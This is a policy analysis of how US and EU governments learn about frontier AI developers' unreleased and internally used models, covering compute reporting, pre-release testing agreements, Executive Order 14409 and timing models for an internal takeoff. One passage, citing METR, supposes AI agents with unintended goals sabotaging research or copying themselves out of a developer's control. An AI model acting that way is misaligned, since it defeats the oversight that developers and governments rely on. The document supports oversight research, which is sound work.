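# Government visibility into AI developers' unreleased capabilities

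## Unreleased models and the time available for a warning

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use new models internally before selling them, and some models are never sold. Governments have learned what AI can do mostly from products on the market. Since 2023, legislators and officials in the United States and the European Union have looked for ways to learn earlier, such as reports on computing power, tests before release, summaries of how companies use their own models, and legal protection for employees who report concerns. These measures address several dangers, including model theft, the use of models in weapons development, and rapid advances that officials learn about too late. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they came to do most of it, capabilities could increase rapidly inside one company while its public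 products stayed the same. Officials could respond only if they learned of the increase and understood it before it ended.

### From training to release

The initial training run for a frontier model can take three months or more. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, and the developer saves snapshots along the way. When a snapshot looks good enough, employees start using it to write code, run experiments and evaluate other models while safety tests go on. Customers get access later, if at all. Their version usually refuses harmful requests and has narrow permissions, whereas staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request.

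Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives dates for this sequence. Early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) before opening it to widespread internal use. An early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic published its assessment and announced that it would provide the model only to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work.

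Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this leaves out models that customers can also buy but that do privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data. The objection is a good one, because a developer could speed up its own research with a model already on sale by running many more copies of it with wider permissions. For the purposes of a warning, internal use therefore means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders ever get access, while an unreleased model is one that outsiders cannot access.

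### Why the strongest models stay inside, and for how long

Safety testing accounts for some of the delay. Stix and colleagues argue that developers also have a commercial motive, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive labour, and a model that can replace them or make them more productive could be worth more in internal use than in licence fees. Release also helps rivals, who can use the model or train their own on its outputs. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research.

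In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release research-capable models. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. One participant predicted that a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller, cheaper models derived from it. The sample is small, but developers have already begun to split their products. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners only.

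The evidence on how long models stay inside is patchy, partly because companies seldom say when internal use began:

| Model | Known interval | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 6 months | internal availability to release |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | over a year | completion to public availability |
| o1 (OpenAI) | about 10 months | first known existence to release |
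| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | at least 3 weeks | an outside tester's access to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 6 weeks | internal use to announcement |

The figures for GPT-4 and Voice Engine come from Stix and colleagues. Those for GPT-5 and Mythos Preview come from Delaney and colleagues, who caution that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for longer than the three weeks it disclosed. The o1 figure comes from Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

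OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a more recent case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that training experiments on Astra-class models were under way in July 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it judged that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. Astra came out on September 3, at least four weeks after those experiments. OpenAI's account gives no date for the model's first internal use.

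Buck attributes the shorter recent gaps to competition, since a company with close rivals can't risk holding back its best model. Buck guesses that, overall, a well-connected outsider who joined a frontier developer would gain about as much as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck expects this advantage to shrink at first and then perhaps grow a great deal. If one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it would feel less pressure to release anything, and a government relying on product launches would know least about the company's capabilities when it most needed to know.

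AI models can also cause harm before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, criticised safety policies that rely on a test just before launch. Such a test suits products that mainly put the buyer at risk, but METR argued that a powerful model endangers the public as soon as it exists, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and AI agents with unintended goals may sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's control. METR accepted that testing before release prevents many harms, but it wanted developers at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review partly met this minimum, as does the alignment evaluation that OpenAI now requires a model to pass before internal use, according to its system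 card for Astra. Both are the developers' own checks, and neither by itself gives a government any information. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the main US and EU rules of 2025 left gaps in the oversight of internal use.

### How long an internal takeoff might last

An internal takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability inside one developer. AI models do AI research that produces better models, which then do more research, faster. Software improvements can speed up this research almost immediately, while new chips require factories and take years to produce, so most estimates consider only software.

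*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit recent calculation of how quickly AI progress could accelerate. Once AI does all of the research, software quality, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra output comes from extra research labour and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before. Estimates from the history of three branches of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

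Seventeen months leaves less time for a warning than it seems to, because the pace of improvement keeps increasing. On the same figures, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, and the last four together, a sixteenfold improvement, take little more than three months. An official who first heard of the process after 14 months would have only about three months left to respond.

The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and it assumes that the ratio of λ to β stays constant. The underlying data are also weak. For two of the three research branches, the 90% range for this ratio extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

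*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* runs many simulations that start from full automation of AI research and draw their main parameters from wide ranges. In about 60% of them, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happen in one year or less, and in about 40% they happen in four months or less. For ten years of progress, the figures are about 20% and 10%. These results depend on an assumption that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before hitting limits, which the paper acknowledges involves "a fair amount of guesswork". *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the widely read AI 2027 scenario, considers how AI could advance from a superhuman coder to "wildly superhuman capabilities" over months to years. Its median forecast is faster than about four fifths of the simulated outcomes.

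Sceptics such as Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* contrasts this view with its own. At recent rates, a tenfold gain is about one year of progress, so even if it came all at once, models would advance by roughly one generation, which would be much less of an emergency.

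Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become near-vertical unless the time needed for each round of AI improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round had to wait for a three-month training run, not even one could be completed during a 30-day takeoff. Chan and colleagues point out that developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly training the same model further, though nobody knows how far that can go. METR (2026), summarising an economic model that two of its researchers built with seven economists, lists data, computing power and experiments as possible bottlenecks. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". It also calls its own numerical estimates very loose.

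The estimates start from different points, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say when an explosion begins. No one can responsibly give a single figure for how long a takeoff would last. It makes more sense to ask how a reporting system would perform if the takeoff lasted one, three or six months.

### A rule for warning in time

A warning comes in time if the information reaches officials, and they understand it, while they can still act. Suppose a takeoff lasts *D* days. The developer reports to government every *T* days and needs *d* days after the end of each period to file. Officials then need *L* days to understand the report and *A* days to do something about it. (This *A* is a number of days and has nothing to do with software quality.) If the takeoff begins at a random point in the reporting cycle, the wait until the period closes is equally likely to be anything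 from zero to *T* days. The warning is in time if that wait is no longer than *D* − *d* − *L* − *A*. So:

**chance of warning in time = (*D* − *d* − *L* − *A*) / *T***

A negative result counts as 0, and anything above 1 counts as 1.

This example uses quarterly reports, so *T* is 90 days, with 10 days for filing, 5 for understanding and 15 for action. These inputs are illustrative, although three months is the standard interval for reports on internal use under California's frontier AI law. The table adds monthly reports for comparison.

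| Length of takeoff | Days to spare (*D* − *d* − *L* − *A*) | Chance with quarterly reports | Chance with monthly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 30 | one third | 1 |
| 90 days | 60 | two thirds | 1 |
| 180 days | 150 | 1 | 1 |

More frequent reports help a great deal if a takeoff lasts two or three months. They don't help at all if it lasts 30 days, because filing a report, reading it and acting on it take the whole month, and only shortening those steps would help.

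The alternative is a report triggered by a particular event, such as a model reaching a stated level of ability. This avoids waiting for a reporting cycle, but the developer has to recognise the event within *D* − *d* − *L* − *A* days, where *d* is now the legal deadline. With a 72-hour deadline and a 30-day takeoff, the developer has 7 days to do this. With a 15-day deadline, the warning would be late even if the developer noticed the event on the first day.

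A week is a short time to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that compresses two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any previous model. Periodic reports can also fall behind a developer's newest models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, after six weeks of internal use, the strongest model in its latest regular Risk Report was still the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic covered Mythos Preview in a separate update.

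The rule optimistically assumes that reports are honest and legible, and that the first one after a takeoff starts will reveal it. A developer whose reporting period closed two days after the start would probably have nothing unusual to report. If the signs took 20 days to appear, the chance of a timely warning of a 90-day takeoff under quarterly reporting would fall from two thirds to about 44%.

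Applying the rule to an actual law or agreement requires knowing what triggers a disclosure, who sends it to whom, how long it takes to arrive and how the recipient can check it. The trigger determines whether the reporting interval or the developer's alertness matters. The choice of recipient affects the time needed for reading and acting, since an office without AI specialists will read slowly and one without authority to act must pass the warning on. The formula has no term for checking, so it would score a prompt but misleading report as highly as a prompt and accurate one.

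## Reports of computing power: the 2023 US order and the EU notice

A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for months to train a frontier model, so governments first tried to learn about new models early by asking developers about their computing power, or compute. Developers usually have to report only if training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The United States set its threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, and the European Union set its threshold at 10^25.

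### The US order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to. These were broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to tell the federal government about:

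- training under way or planned, and its security
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model

The 2023 US order required anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting requirement for models applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

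Congress had passed no law requiring such reports. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that the order directed Commerce to use its powers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that allows the government to survey industries important to national defence.

Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second, including their plans for the next six months. Officials would then have sent follow-up questions. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial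 Intelligence Models* (2024), would have made the reports due on the 15th of January, April, July and October and given companies 30 days to answer the questions. After its first report, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this in later quarters, so it could not have hidden a run just by not reporting.

The rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed in June 2026, which asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine some new models early.

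### The EU notice

The EU AI Act's compute-based reporting duty is still in force. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show this. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk.

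The notice is useful as a warning mainly because of the second starting point, learning that a model will meet the condition. According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. Even a provider that waited until it crossed 10^25 would have to report fairly early in a large run. If a run uses 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days, it crosses the EU threshold on day 9, and the notice is due by day 23.

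The duty to notify took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission's power to fine these providers. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the date of each notice, so outsiders cannot tell whether providers met the two-week deadline. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before that point. A developer that intended to keep a model in-house could therefore argue that it owed no notice.

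### What a compute report shows

From a compute report, officials learn that a large training run has begun or will begin soon, how large it is, and who has the hardware. They can use this to schedule tests, ask about security, and count the companies near the frontier.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for this approach, arguing that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can estimate compute from a training plan, before they have a model to test. Large runs are also hard to hide completely, because they need purchased chips, visible buildings and a lot of electricity. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Critics such as Omaar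 (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of compute thresholds while the US rule was still a draft.

The defence is persuasive when the threshold is used to filter new products, but it is harder to apply to an internal takeoff, because capability could rise without a new training run large enough to report.

### What it misses

Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to emphasise reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The EU total includes later training done before release. But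 a provider notifies the Commission only once per model, so it would not have to send another notice if it kept improving the model.

Neither threshold counts the compute that a company uses to run a finished model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around the first stage of training would fit badly as developers turned to reasoning at run time. More recent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute support this. *More compute, more capability* shows that letting an AI agent use more compute on a task enables it to solve harder tasks, with no change in training compute. For an internal takeoff this is the most serious omission, since a company that put many copies of an existing model to work on AI research would have no new training run to report.

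Better algorithms weaken the threshold in a different way, by reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today needs

**10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25**

operations a year from now, and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It drops below the EU threshold after roughly 15 months. If the same rate had held ever since Biden signed the order, a model equivalent to a 10^26 model of October 2023 would now take only about 4 × 10^23 operations. That last figure stretches an average over three years, and some improvements may only work at large scale, so it indicates the direction better than the exact size of the change.

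A fixed threshold can still cover frontier models if developers put their savings into ever larger training runs. Anthropic's recent figures show that they do not always do so.

### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These include some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning, so adding the later stages of training would not bring these models above the threshold.

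If Biden's order had survived with its original threshold, most of Anthropic's new models in 2026 would therefore not have required a training report. One reply to the LessWrong post points out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the threshold. The order might then have covered the models that mattered most, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures for individual models needed to check this. The EU notice does better on this evidence, because Kaplan's statement doesn't place any frontier model below 10^25.

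The statement covers released models only. Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Governments want to know this kind of fact early, and this one became public because Anthropic chose to answer a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

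Kaplan still regards compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The low totals are compatible with this view because a company needs compute for experiments, generating data and running its AI researchers, as well as for the final training run. Several proposals therefore cover more than a single run.

### Proposed repairs

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest fix, but it would cover many ordinary models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They also consider a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest run so far, which would include about 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold would keep officials' workload steady, but they would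 need to know the size of the largest run, and an unusually efficient model could still fall below the threshold. Changing a threshold can also be slow. California's legislators amended their frontier AI bill, SB 53, to remove the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used both computing operations and cost to decide which models it covered. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, one of the bill's tests for modified models was whether the modification cost more than $10 million at cloud prices. A test based on the cost of a single run has much the same weakness as a compute threshold, because a developer that needs a sixth of the operations also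 pays roughly a sixth of the price.

A test based on a company's total spending is more robust, because no frontier developer would escape it by becoming more efficient. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists annual AI research spending above $500 million among its criteria, along with a 10^26 threshold that a commission could adjust. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $500 million about every five days. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, but Anthropic would still clearly exceed the spending threshold. Because it would do so every year, the test is useful for deciding who must report but not for detecting changes inside the company.

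The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* describes the record-keeping and reporting requirements in Biden's order for foreign customers of US cloud services. If Congress extended these requirements to domestic customers, officials could compare cloud providers' reports with a developer's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some frontier developers mainly rent their compute, so a register of cluster owners would often list the company that owns the chips and not the developer using them. Reports from cloud providers would identify these developers, but they would reveal less about a company such as Google, which runs its own data centres. A provider that can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, also may not be able to tell whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or running AI systems that do research.

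Reports on how developers divide their compute come closest to measuring the activity that would drive a takeoff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three regular public measures and gave a first snapshot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute during July 13–20, and safety work about 6%. If the share for AI-driven research jumped to 50% within a month, officials would have good reason to call the company.

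*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed design. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the hours and the model. It would sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that does not. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would then publish them, perhaps every two weeks. The scheme is mainly meant to verify a slowdown, but it would also serve as a warning system. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version by labeling capability research as something else or moving it to outside hardware. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

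Even an accurate allocation report could miss a takeoff that came from better algorithms. A company might devote the same 64% of its compute to capability research in June and August, but make five times as much progress with it in August. Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and would capture some of this change. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so officials would also need other measures.

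### How much warning compute reports give

The US proposal would have given officials up to six months' notice of a large run that a company planned well ahead. At worst, a company that planned and started a run just after one filing date would have reported it three months later, about when the initial training ended. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster that barely met the proposal's definition could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the whole run could fall between two filings. The EU notice is due sooner, within two weeks.

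An internal takeoff leaves less time. The table applies the rule for warning in time, again allowing officials 5 days to understand a report and 15 to act. For the US proposal, it shows the chance of a warning in time both if the first filing is enough and if officials also need the company's answers 30 days later. For reports on compute allocation every two weeks, it assumes that auditing and filing take 10 days.

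| Length of takeoff | US proposal, first filing | US proposal, with answers | Allocation reports every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 28% | 0 | 1 |
| 90 days | 61% | 28% | 1 |
| 180 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for allocation reports depend on prompt filing. Anthropic published its July snapshot on September 17, 59 days after the week it described. If a report arrived that late and officials needed another 20 days to understand it and act, any takeoff shorter than 79 days would end before they acted.

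Allocation reports would reveal a takeoff only if AI-driven research took a visibly larger share of compute. The US proposal would have revealed one only if the takeoff involved a new cluster or a run above 10^26 operations. If the takeoff happened on existing chips, with models that took as little compute to train as most of this year's Claude releases, the proposal would have had no chance of giving a warning at any length in the table.

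## US government testing of models before release

Officials can learn the size of a training run from a compute report, but not what the resulting model can do. Testing the model could reveal a jump in ability even if training took little computing power. Two voluntary programmes give the US government access for such tests. The Commerce Department has signed agreements with five frontier developers since 2024, and an executive order of June 2026 added a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, has a central role. Both focus on models that developers are preparing to offer to outside users. A company that plans to use a model only internally has no duty under either programme to let officials test it, or even to tell them it exists.

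### The testing agreements

The Commerce Department's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its name recently changed again, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most documents about its testing use CAISI.

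In August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", along with joint research on evaluation. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. A company that broke its agreement by withholding a model would therefore not be breaking the law.

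CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on May 5, 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda. Axios saw the expansion as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

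By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that "remain unreleased". Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write, and a tester who sees only the refusal will underestimate its capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

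These evaluations show that officials sometimes see models before the public does, but not how early. NIST gives no breakdown of the 40 evaluations, so some may have taken place after launch. A model that "remains unreleased" could be a week from launch or a system the company will never sell.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a programme that works as follows:

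1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold on it.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
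5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The section ends by ruling out any reading of it that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The 30 days are a maximum. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90. The period is counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. Access could therefore begin earlier than CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* suggests when it describes the order as asking for previews before public release. But internal use can start even earlier. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing access for partners, so a 30-day window would have opened 12 days after employees began using it.

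The NSA's role has drawn criticism. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models qualify. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, who objects that developers may withhold a model but have no way to refuse the label or contest the secret benchmark it is based on.

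Koopman's objection is strongest for models on the market, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. The NSA can't benchmark a model that exists only on the developer's servers unless the developer gives it access, so for those models the designation is in practice voluntary, like the rest of the programme.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on August 1, and the administration said it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. A few days later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many details remained confidential.

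It is also unclear which companies have joined the new programme. Five have agreements with CAISI, but those agreements don't show that any of them is taking part. In late August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the agency's ambitions for the programme and noted that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Taken literally, "all" would include models that never leave the company, but nothing in the order requires companies to grant that access.

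*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only big companies had read the government's review framework, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Smaller developers have a practical reason to want this too, because they can't prepare for a review without knowing its terms.

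The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, amid allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

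The order calls for a classified benchmark, and the government has good reason to keep it secret. If it published the test questions, developers could train models on them, and foreign governments would learn which hacking skills worry American officials most. These concerns don't apply to the framework's rules on who can take part, when access begins and what happens to the results, and the order doesn't call for the framework to be classified.

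The secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the framework has terms on models that companies use internally but don't plan to release. The order's public text is the only firm evidence, and judging by that text, the programme does little to cover such models.

### Models that a company never plans to release

The table separates what the agreements and the order allow from what they require.

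| Route | What a developer may do | What it must do | Does it reach a model that will never be released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Share models before and after release; do joint research | Nothing legally binding under the 2024 memoranda; NIST announced no legal duty in 2026 | Only if the company offers the model |
| Order 14409: consultation | Ask whether a model under development qualifies | Nothing | Yes, if the company asks |
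| Order 14409: early access | Give access for up to 30 days before partners get the model | Nothing | No, because there is no planned release to count back from |

The consultation clause comes closest to covering internal use. It refers to "model(s) under development" and does not mention release, so a developer could consult about a model it does not plan to release. A company that did not want to consult could argue that a finished model its staff use daily is no longer under development. If a company did consult and the NSA designated the model, the order provides for no next step, because the access period counts back from a planned release to partners and no such release would be planned.

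The looser CAISI agreements cover "other research" as well as evaluation, and CAISI has already tested unreleased models, so a willing company could probably arrange a test of an internal one within the existing relationship. But officials would first have to know that the model existed, and neither of NIST's announcements mentions a duty to tell CAISI when a company starts using a new model internally.

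The clause against licensing would not prevent Congress from filling this gap by requiring companies to notify the government of internal use. The clause only limits how agencies can interpret one section of the order, and it concerns permission to develop or release a model, which a notification law would not require.

Release also determines whether a test could give a warning in time. Suppose officials get the full 30 days of access before partners receive the model, and they need 10 days to test it, 5 to understand the results and 15 to act. They finish on the day of the partner release, so the warning is in time only if that release comes before the takeoff ends. If the company gives only 10 days of access, the release has to come at least 20 days before the end. If the company decides the model is worth more for internal use and cancels the release, officials get no warning from this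 testing, however long the takeoff lasts.

This calculation is generous because it assumes that the model lent to officials shows signs of the takeoff. A company could lend them a model finished before the acceleration began, while its staff were already using a much better successor.

### What a cyber benchmark could miss

The order's threshold is based on a model's skill at hacking, and most of its other provisions also concern computer security. IAPS, an AI policy institute, lists among them a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, funding for AI tools that find them, and new routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service reports that the order set deadlines of only 30 days for the clearinghouse and the search for funding.

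A cyber benchmark could still detect some of the capability gains that matter in an internal takeoff. Hacking and AI research both require strong programming and the ability to sustain a long task, so a model that had become much better at one would often be better at the other. But a hacking test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a promising experiment or work out why a training run failed. A developer could improve these skills in a specialised research model without making it a better hacker. Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy framework in June that lists automated research and development and offensive cyber operations as separate dangers, alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

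A threshold is also a poor way to measure change. Once a company's current model qualifies as a covered frontier model, its successor probably will too, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Officials could compare the underlying scores, but only while the benchmark was hard enough to distinguish the models.

Even a perfect test of research skill wouldn't show how many copies of the model the company is running or what those copies are doing. To learn that, officials would need the company's records as well as the model.

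CAISI has more room to adapt and could add tests of models' ability to do AI research without waiting for a new order. NIST says that CAISI's work covers capabilities and risks related to national security, and that its agreements with developers are flexible enough to respond to advances in AI.

### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluation

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a plan that would make some testing compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it and raise its standing by having its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation "before public release".

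CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* repeated the company's view that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

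In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of the blueprint with the same title, Khan (2026) argues that the "mandatory" testing is close to "advisory". Under the deadline rule, a release goes ahead automatically if CAISI runs late, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* collects early reactions, including a complaint that the plan leaves unclear what should happen if an evaluation finds a model too dangerous.

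For warning officials about internal use, the government's lack of a veto over releases matters less than when evaluations are required. Officials could still learn what a model can do from an evaluation that couldn't stop its release. But if evaluations are required only before a public release, a model that is only used internally would never have to be evaluated.

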